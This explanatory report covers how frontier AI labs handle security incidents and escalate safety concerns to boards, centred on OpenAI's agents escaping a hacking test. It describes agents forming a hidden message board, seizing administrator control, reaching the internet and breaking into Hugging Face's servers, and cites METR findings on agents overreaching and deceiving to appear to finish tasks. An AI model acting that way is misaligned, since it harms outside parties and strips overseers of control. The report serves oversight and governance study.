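# Security incidents at frontier AI labs and the escalation of safety concerns to boards

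## What security incidents, escalation and boards are

After a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on keeping future AI from causing serious harm, argued in a memo to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024; he called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company said his concerns had not led to it, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report that made the breach public.

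A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A security incident is an event in which someone or something gains access, takes information or acts in a computer system without authorisation. The definition includes "something" because labs now run agents, AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools over many steps, and some agents have broken into systems themselves. Escalation means passing a concern or an alert to people with more authority to act on it. Most alerts are not escalated far, but a few reach the directors.

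### What a frontier lab has to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, a US research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because a thief could exploit the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

A lab cannot undo a theft of model weights. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, Hugging Face replaced at least two of the credentials they had taken, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. But a copied model runs without the lab's permission, and its new holder can put it on other machines, retrain it to drop its safeguards and pass it on. Fixing the security flaw protects the lab's next model but doesn't recover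 the stolen one. An alert about possible copying is therefore far more useful while the copying is under way than an hour after it ends.

Research secrets are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It reports that such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Two years at that pace is three halvings, so a rival who obtained two years' worth of insights could reach the same result with roughly an eighth of the computing power.

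A lab can keep model weights on a few secured servers, but its insights are spread across code on developers' hard drives, documents, chat threads and people's heads. An employee can accidentally reveal one over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways insights could leak. The experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in a lab's staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for adversaries at every level of capability. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 took this kind of material from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its models.

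Customer data is the most familiar asset on the list, and the one with the clearest rules. The US National Association of Corporate Directors' *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026) warns boards that a company may have to notify affected customers, often within 72 hours. Those rules can lead a lab to underrate breaches that expose no customer data. OpenAI's executives kept the 2023 breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, which is a poor test for a company whose main asset is its research.

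A lab also has to protect other people's systems from its own agents. Labs test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems and the internet. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, besides Hugging Face, they reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another, unnamed service. Ordinary security practice treats the company as the target, but here the company was the source, and the people harmed had no warning and no contract with it that covered such an incident.

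### Incidents and concerns

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guide to classifying computer events, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, including a single login attempt. An event becomes a cybersecurity incident when it, without legal authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or the information in it, whether by exposing that information, corrupting it or making it unavailable. A violation of law or security policy, or an imminent threat of one, also qualifies.

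The word "imminently" is useful to a lab because it extends the definition to some near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. During the July 2026 episode, for example, agents planted a tampered file where other OpenAI systems might have run it, and OpenAI found no evidence that any of them ran it. The definition also doesn't require a human intruder. Nelson and colleagues' examples all begin with an attacker, but the wording applies equally to an agent that leaves its sandbox and uses a stranger's credentials.

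A safety concern is a staff member's stated worry that the lab's conduct or models could cause serious harm. It can be well founded even if nothing has gone wrong yet. After a security incident, investigators can often determine from logs what got in, when, and what it took. But a safety concern is partly a forecast, so competent people with the same logs may disagree about it.

A security incident can raise a safety concern, as the Hugging Face break-in did. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. Engineers can patch a security hole, but patching doesn't address a model's tendency to look for holes when a task is hard, and a researcher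 might reasonably worry that the next model will look harder.

This makes it less obvious whom to tell. A security team has a duty rota and a procedure, but there may be neither for a worry about how the lab trains its models. OpenAI conceded after the incident that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that a response may need specialists from several teams. When several teams might be responsible for a problem, each can assume that another one is.

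### From engineer to board

Alerts usually come from an engineer or a monitoring tool. An engineer who sees something odd can stop their own work, save the logs and report it. They usually cannot shut down a colleague's experiment, and they do not speak for the company.

The alarm goes to an on-call responder, the employee on duty who receives alerts and decides the first response. Nelson and colleagues write that incident handlers verify that an incident has happened, gather evidence, decide what to deal with first and limit the damage. In many companies the responder also assigns a severity level, which determines who must be told about the incident and how quickly. An alert with a low severity level may go no further than the responder.

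On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents being tested. Axios reported that the on-call staff determined that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which leaves it unclear who, if anyone, made the decision. The company has since promised to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

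It has also changed what responders do when they are unsure. OpenAI now runs monitors that scan models' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A fairly junior person on a night shift can therefore stop costly work without being sure that anything is wrong, but this will only work if nobody penalizes them for doing so.

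The security chief, usually called the chief information security officer, comes next. NACD describes the typical owner of incident response as a senior executive with authority across departments, which a responder lacks. The security chief can call in lawyers and researchers, raise the severity level, hire outside investigators and cut off systems. How far those powers go depends on company policy. Nelson and colleagues say such a policy usually specifies which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. At a frontier lab, the policy has to cover training runs and tests as well as servers.

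Executives make the decisions that cost the company money or damage its reputation. They oversee and fund the response, and may reserve drastic steps for themselves, such as shutting down or rebuilding a critical service. They also decide, with their lawyers, whom to tell outside the company. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses what the models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to management, which makes the decisions.

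A board committee is a small group of directors who oversee one subject on behalf of the full board. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation board oversees the company's safety and security practices. A committee can generally question executives, ask for documents and seek outside advice. Its power to order a halt depends on its charter and varies between labs.

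Only the full board can take steps such as replacing the chief executive or changing how much risk the company accepts. The board can delegate oversight of cyber risks to a committee, but *Cyber Ready Boards*, a briefing note by the law firm BCLP, says the board must still stay aware of those risks, so directors outside the committee have to pay attention too.

In practice, alerts skip steps, and a high-severity one may go to the security chief and an executive at the same time. Many companies also run an internal reporting channel, which lets employees raise concerns, sometimes anonymously, without going through their own manager. One reason to have such a channel is the risk of retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a concern. A memo addressed to the directors, like Aschenbrenner's, bypasses the chain entirely.

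### Inside the company, to an authority, in public

Escalation keeps a matter inside the company, among people who owe it confidentiality. Reporting to an authority takes the matter to the police, a regulator or another public body, which may be able to demand records and may keep what it learns private. Some laws require a report when a critical safety incident occurs, and each law has its own definition of that term. Public disclosure, by the company or an employee, is irreversible and informs everyone at once, including competitors and attackers.

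A company can do any one of these without the others. In April 2023 OpenAI's executives told their staff about the breach at a company meeting, but did not tell the public or the FBI. Hugging Face reported a 2026 attack to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) in TIME. It announced the attack publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. Telling the victim is separate from reporting to an authority or making a public statement. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

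An employee's choice of how to raise a concern carries personal risk. Writing to directors is escalation, while talking to a reporter is going public, which an employer is likely to treat as a breach of confidence whatever the merits of the concern. The two can be hard to separate afterwards. According to the news site The Information, as cited in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024), Aschenbrenner was dismissed over an alleged leak to journalists.

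### What a board can see

A board of directors is the group with ultimate responsibility for overseeing a company. Management, meaning the chief executive and the staff below, runs it. According to NACD, the board provides strategic oversight and agrees with management on how much risk the company will take, while management carries that out and reports back. Directors do not normally give responders technical instructions during an incident, such as unplugging a server, but they later question how the incident was handled.

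Directors can ask about an incident only if they know it happened. They typically meet a few times a year, and many have jobs elsewhere. They do not read alerts or sit in the researchers' chat channels. They mostly know what executives choose to tell them, after each person in the chain has shortened the story a little. This is usually harmless, since a board that received every detail would struggle to make sense of it. It becomes a problem when the board should be examining the executives' own decisions, because it then relies on the executives' account of what they did.

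NACD advises directors to "trust but verify" by getting direct, unfiltered reports from the security chief and the company's top lawyer, meeting them one to one, and checking management's version against outside assessments. This helps only to a degree, because management pays the security chief and can usually dismiss them, and an outside assessor sees only what the company lets them see.

Directors also have to understand what they are told. In NACD's 2025 surveys, 45% of 86 private-company directors and 34% of 156 public-company directors said it was very or extremely important for their board to improve its cybersecurity expertise. The surveys covered companies in general, and directors at a frontier lab probably need to understand more than most. They may have to judge whether an agent's odd behaviour comes from a software fault or a problem in its training, which a career in network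 security does not necessarily prepare them to do.

Whether the board hears of an incident often depends on thresholds that management set in advance. In NACD's model answer, the response plan specifies when to brief directors, based on an incident's financial, legal or reputational impact. An AI agent that escapes its sandbox but does no visible damage might not meet any of these thresholds.

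## Deciding whether an incident should reach the board

Escalation thresholds based on visible damage can miss much of what goes wrong at a frontier lab. The reasons to escalate an incident depend partly on whether it was caused by an outside intruder, an employee, a supplier, a careless release, or one of the lab's own agents.

### Intruders from outside

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that malicious code hidden in a common open-source library had infected two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers reached some of the company's internal code repositories and stole a limited number of credentials, such as keys and passwords. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company began replacing them and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no evidence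 that the attackers had reached customer data or misused the credentials.

The damage seems to have been small, so a security engineer who wanted to escalate the incident would probably point to the history. OpenAI was already rolling out defences against this type of attack after an earlier one involving Axios (a software library, not the news outlet), but the two infected devices had not yet received them. A repeat like this suggests that the company knows how to fix the problem but is fixing it slowly, and executives control the budget and priorities that determine the pace.

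The 2023 breach worried staff because the hacker had taken research discussions, and Aschenbrenner feared that a foreign government could do the same. Responders rarely know in the first days whether an intruder works for a state, so the lab usually has to weigh this fear with little evidence.

### Theft by employees

An employee who steals files has a valid password and often a legitimate reason to open them. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account from about May 2022 to April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. During those months Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December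 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires the thief to have known or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts and let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trial evidence had not tied the people Ding worked with in China to the Chinese state (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Ding received a sentence of a year in prison less one day, plus nearly $190,000 in restitution and a small fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the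 US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

An FBI investigation and an 11-day trial did not prove a link to the Chinese state. A lab can't wait for that standard of proof before deciding whom to tell. Staff should escalate when there is a plausible sign of state involvement, such as an employee's undisclosed work for a foreign company, and say how weak the evidence is.

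xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges that one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, copied trade secrets on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. The company discovered the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs, eight days before Li was due to start the new job, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI also alleges that Li confessed in writing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. xAI sued OpenAI separately for encouraging the theft and lost: in June 2026 a judge dismissed that case for the second time, with no further chance to amend it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

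Labs tend to escalate suspected theft by an employee quickly, because lawyers must decide whether to confront the suspect and a rival may already have the files. They also have to keep the escalation confidential, because the on-call responder may work closely with the suspect, who could destroy evidence after hearing of the inquiry.

### Suppliers and mistakes

On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, discovered that an attacker had broken into its systems and copied a dataset. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published a notice the next day. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats or passwords, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected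 some ChatGPT users, whom it had already notified.

Because customer data was involved, there was little doubt that lawyers and executives had to know. A leak of the lab's own material is easier to dismiss as an embarrassment. In March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos, a powerful unreleased model. Days later it accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). A post on X made the second leak public. Anthropic called that leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

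Calling the March leak a mistake rather than a breach is defensible, since nobody broke in. But if a lab's escalation rules cover only breaches, calling an incident a mistake can end the discussion too early. Competitors could read the code whether or not anyone broke in. Claude Code's source had also leaked once before, in February 2025, so a manager looking only at the March leak would have missed that it was a repeat.

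In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Anthropic's Mythos model without permission since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed where the model was hosted using information from an earlier breach at another company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

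Nothing in those reports suggests that the group copied the model weights or used Mythos for attacks. But Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. Executives had made and announced that safety decision, so they and any directors who had relied on it needed to know that the restriction had failed.

Staff may also escalate because they think management ignored them the first time. In June 2026 Meta exposed employee data, including private conversations and performance information, from a programme that tracks activity on workers' laptops. Some employees wrote on internal forums that this validated concerns they had raised when the tracking began in April, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly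 accessed the data. A board would need to hear both the employees' complaint and Meta's response, since both can be true.

### Agents acting outside their limits

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined this problem at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot study in early 2026, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that May. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

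METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own and no human knows about it or has approved it. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

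METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, part of the evidence on motive, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if the companies had applied it.

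According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is somewhat reassuring about agents' motives, but an agent that attacks a company's systems while trying to finish a task still harms that company.

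The 44 incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only those that looked most interesting. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google's or Meta's publications, which may reflect what those companies disclose more than how their agents behave. METR also could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not reported.

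METR acknowledged other weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor particularly relevant. For a director, the report is therefore good evidence that these things happen, but weak evidence that nothing worse does.

Staff have the strongest reason to escalate an agent's behaviour when the agent reaches other people's systems, as in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic later scanned 481 million of its models' transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. In one incident, a model attacked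 a real company's website in four runs.

### How severity levels work

The responder assigns an event a severity level based on what is known at the time, and should revise it as facts arrive. The level determines whom to tell, and usually also how often those people get updates and who may close the case. Many technology companies give more serious events lower numbers, so "Sev 1" is more serious than "Sev 3", and some reserve "Sev 0" for emergencies.

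Traditional scales mostly measure damage: which systems stopped working, what information got out and how hard it will be to recover. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), Meta graded an incident Sev 1 in March 2026 after an AI agent gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval. This exposed sensitive company and user data to employees for about two hours. A short, internal exposure can evidently receive a high grade if the data is sensitive enough.

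Labs have added scales that grade a model's behaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months. OpenAI reserved the highest level for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan. No real session reached that level. About 1,000 sessions reached a moderate level and went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams, although many of these came from staff testing the system.

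The two types of scale can grade the same incident differently. When Anthropic assessed its own incidents, it gave weight to its models having stuck to the exercises they were set, worked alone and not hidden evidence. Those are sensible reasons to think that a model isn't scheming, but they don't reduce the harm to the company whose website the model attacked. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. A lab should grade damage and behaviour separately and use the higher grade to decide whom to tell about the incident.

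METR's grading is useful for near misses because it doesn't depend on damage, so an attempt that fails because of luck can still get a high grade. It has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

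### Who should hear, and how soon

A workable scheme for a frontier lab, combining labs' published practices with ordinary incident response, might look like this:

| Feature of the event | Who hears first | When directors hear |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails | On-call responder, immediately | In a quarterly count, unless attempts grow more frequent or more capable |
| Severe alert that nobody can explain | On-call responder, who pauses the activity after 30 minutes; then the security chief | When it matches a row below |
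| Possible copying of model weights | Security chief and chief executive, within an hour | The same day, before confirmation |
| Agent or intruder uses the lab's systems to harm outsiders | Security chief, top lawyer and the people harmed, the same day | Within 24 hours |
| Theft of research secrets, or signs of a state actor | Security chief and top lawyer, the same day | Within 72 hours |
| Exposure of customer data | Security chief and top lawyer, the same day | Within 72 hours if large; otherwise at the next meeting |
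| Same cause as an earlier incident | The manager above whoever closed the earlier case | At the next committee meeting, with both cases described |
| Credible claim that executives are playing an incident down | Chair of the board committee | Immediately |

The 30-minute limit is OpenAI's, and the immediate alert for a failed escape follows Anthropic's practice. The deadlines for directors are judgments, and a lab could reasonably choose others, but the order matters more than the exact times. Copying of weights comes first because nobody can reverse it, so a director who hears a day late may have nothing left to decide. If an event matches several rows, the shortest deadline should apply.

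### Three hard examples

A breach that touches no customer data is the easiest to under-report. Under a rule based only on customer records, neither the 2023 breach nor the May 2026 breach at OpenAI would have reached directors. Under the scheme above, directors would hear about the 2023 breach within 72 hours because the hacker took research discussions. The 2026 breach is harder to grade. By the time OpenAI published its account, it had concluded that only credential material had been taken. On that finding, directors would hear about the breach at their next committee meeting because it repeated an earlier attack. But on the first day, responders would have known only that intruders had reached internal code. They should have graded the breach by what the intruders could have taken, and lowered the grade only after a proper investigation showed that less had been taken.

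An agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox usually doesn't need to reach the board. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic now runs to block such attempts in real time, end the task and alert a human. If the classifier blocks the attempt, the responder can log the event. The responder should escalate it if the agent got past one barrier before another stopped it, hid what it was doing or worked with other agents. A sudden rise in attempts after a new round of training should also be escalated, even if every attempt fails. No single alert would reveal that rise, so somebody has to count the attempts and send the count to the people responsible for training.

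The scheme has no row for a vulnerability reported by an outside researcher. If nobody has exploited the flaw yet, the report may not qualify as an incident, and it could sit in an inbox with dozens of trivial ones. The security team should first establish what the flaw would expose, then search the logs for signs that anyone has already used it. A flaw that could expose model weights should go to the security chief the same day. If the logs show that someone used it, or don't go back far enough to rule that out, the lab should treat it as possible copying of weights and tell directors. Researchers often set a date for publishing their findings, and the lab needs to reach a decision well before then.

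### Where to set the threshold

If OpenAI had sent all 1,000 or so moderate alerts to its board, directors would have received about 200 a month, or 600 between quarterly meetings, too many to read carefully. The one alert that mattered would have looked like the rest, and executives could later have claimed, accurately, that the board had been told. Responders who answer dozens of false alarms similarly learn to expect the next one to be false.

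If the threshold for escalation is too high, decisions stay with people who lack both the information and the authority to make them. One example may be the June 2026 alert reported by Axios, after which OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS Research, 2026) treats the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of response as well as of containment. The on-call staff should have called someone with the power to stop the test, though probably not a director.

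The threshold for calling a director should depend on the type of event. An unnecessary call about model weights takes a few hours of senior people's time, while a missed theft can't be undone. Even if 99 in 100 such alarms were false, calling a director each time would probably be worthwhile, provided that they came only a few times a year. Calling about every odd thing an agent does would make the calls worthless. For those events, directors need a regular count, a description of the worst few and an explanation of any change.

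Labs also need a rule about who can lower an incident's severity level, because lowering it can keep the board from seeing the incident. The person who lowers it should record the reason and should not be someone whose project would have to stop if the level stayed the same. Anyone on duty should be able to raise the level easily.

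## From first alert to leadership: OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times first reported the story, and Business Standard also ran it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

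### Warnings before the incident

The employees feared that OpenAI might misjudge how capable the models were or fail to keep them secure. Times reporters saw the messages, so the warning is well documented. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards rests on the word of the two employees, who spoke anonymously. The story doesn't give an exact date for the e-mails, name the executives or identify the tests.

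This concern did reach executives who could have delayed a test, paid for more monitoring or run fewer agents at once, but they decided that the schedule mattered more. Only the board had authority over them, and neither the Times story nor OpenAI's report on the incident shows that any director saw the e-mails.

OpenAI later conceded much of the employees' point. In its August 2026 technical report, it acknowledged that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on staff who used coding agents rather than on research work such as training and testing. It had also deliberately switched off some safeguards for the hacking tests because, according to its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026), it wanted to measure the most the models could do. That is a fair reason to remove the filters that block a model from hacking, but not to stop monitoring the model while it hacks.

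The release schedule probably explains only part of what went wrong. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Pressure to ship could still have affected the testing set-up that both models used, but nobody has shown that better monitoring of the tests mentioned in the e-mails would have prevented the break-in.

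Other staff had complained too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a longer Chinese retelling of the Times story, reports that employees asked for months about monitoring and about flaws in the software OpenAI used to manage its everyday security. The two employees said that each time, the company either brushed the questions aside or moved too slowly. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said some staff had raised worries about security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

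Outside researchers said they had a similar experience. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. One of the firm's researchers said the flaw could have given him full access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI at first questioned Hacktron's methods. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared channel that it was sad the researchers had gone to such lengths to make their point. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

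In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw that could let an attacker on a compromised device read all of a ChatGPT user's private chats. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report sat in OpenAI's bug bounty programme until he wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who answered promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500. If Wardle's account is right, the programme didn't get the report to people who were willing to act, and a researcher without contacts at the company might have waited longer.

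OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes any security report or concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers find. He also said that OpenAI recognised that it needed to move faster and had slowed some development work. As 凤凰网 relays it, the reply doesn't address the two e-mails or what the executives wrote back.

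### May: a message board in the training system

According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training left a note on 12 May asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. It left the note in a service that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, and gradually the agents came to use the service as a message board. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately.

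By 26 May, agents had also used the package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of unauthorised internet access. In OpenAI's account, this is the earliest that anyone at the company knew about either behaviour.

The team could have stopped the problem while it was still easy to fix. Agents had not yet taken over any of OpenAI's systems, and closing the board would have meant repairing one service and perhaps interrupting a few training runs. Waiting did harm that the team may not have seen, because the research prototype was in training while the board and the forbidden internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents and had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. In July, agents running the prototype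 rebuilt the message board after OpenAI had shut it down.

OpenAI did not identify the team, say whom the team told or explain what anyone did next. The right remedy depends on what happened. If the team told nobody, OpenAI needs to teach researchers what to report. If the team reported the sighting and somebody closed the case, the problem lies with whoever had the power to close it.

The May sighting also changes the account that OpenAI staff gave on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference, where they first described the message board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), they said that agents used the board throughout May and June and that staff failed to notice for weeks. Two weeks did pass between the first note and the sighting, but someone who knew only the August talk could easily have concluded that nobody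 at OpenAI had noticed until the summer.

### 27 June: the test continues

ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the incident, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not have to stop.

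A second group at OpenAI now knew about the message board, a month after the first, and also knew that the agents were moving around inside the company's own network. The decision to carry on looks bad in hindsight, but it has a plausible explanation. Security teams constantly get alerts from tests that their own company has authorised, and they usually confirm the source and close the alert. These agents were supposed to be hacking, so a responder who traced the scan to a hacking test might reasonably have thought that this explained the alert.

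ExploitGym assigns each agent a practice system to attack. OpenAI's network wasn't one of these systems, so an agent that scans it is acting outside the test. Somebody who knew how the test worked could have pointed this out in a minute, but Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

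On 27 June, the responders could have had the run stopped, or at least looked harder before letting it continue. The agents had created administrator accounts for themselves the previous evening. When responders investigated the same service on 5 July, they found such an account and other signs of the takeover. A deeper search eight days earlier would probably have found some of the same evidence.

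OpenAI's report omits the alert's severity level, the seniority of the people who gave the advice, and whether they told anyone above them. It also omits how many similar alerts the staff were handling that week, which would help a great deal in judging them. Letting the alert go was a serious lapse if it was the only one of its kind, but the alerting system deserves most of the blame if it was the fortieth from the same test.

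Stopping the test would have meant losing some days of results. By comparison, the blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, puts the computing bill for OpenAI's initial investigation alone at about $7 million, not including the cost of staff who stopped all other work to make repairs.

### 5 to 7 July: repair and restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it went offline. An alert followed on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders discovered that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control, and they opened a security incident. By then the agents had held that control for more than a week. OpenAI found out because of the outage, and agents that used the service less heavily might have kept their access for longer.

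The technical response was quick. Responders took the service down the same day, kept a copy of its storage for investigators and cancelled the agents' login credentials. They had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, with the known routes closed. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI let its hacking tests resume on 7 July.

OpenAI's leaders got involved at this stage, but without knowing the most important fact. The company says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July. On-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, and the internal team had seen it in use almost six weeks earlier, but neither group told the people who were deciding whether to restart.

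Those leaders would probably have made a different decision if they had known about the message board. The evidence they had suggested that an agent had exploited faulty software, and the obvious response was to fix the software. The message board would have shown them that many agents were sharing what they learned. A repair closes one way out, but a group like that will keep looking for others, and any agent that finds one can tell the rest. That is a reason to keep the tests off until someone has worked out why the agents were doing this.

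Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. That afternoon they set up a new message board using a different method.

On 6 July, before the restart, the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to contact outside addresses. OpenAI doesn't say what made those attempts or whether anyone noticed them at the time. They could have come from agents still trying to get out or from engineers testing the repair. Someone reading the log could have found the rejections reassuring in either case.

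Whoever approved restarting the tests had the last clear opportunity to prevent the break-in. OpenAI hasn't identified that person, and its report doesn't make clear whether anyone formally approved the restart. The tests may have resumed once the service they depended on was working again.

### 8 to 17 July: Hugging Face finds out first

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert to its staff between 5 July and 19 July. During that time, agents collected login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used some of them to break into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the research group Redwood Research, covers what the agents did that week but not how OpenAI handled it, so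 it can't establish who knew what.

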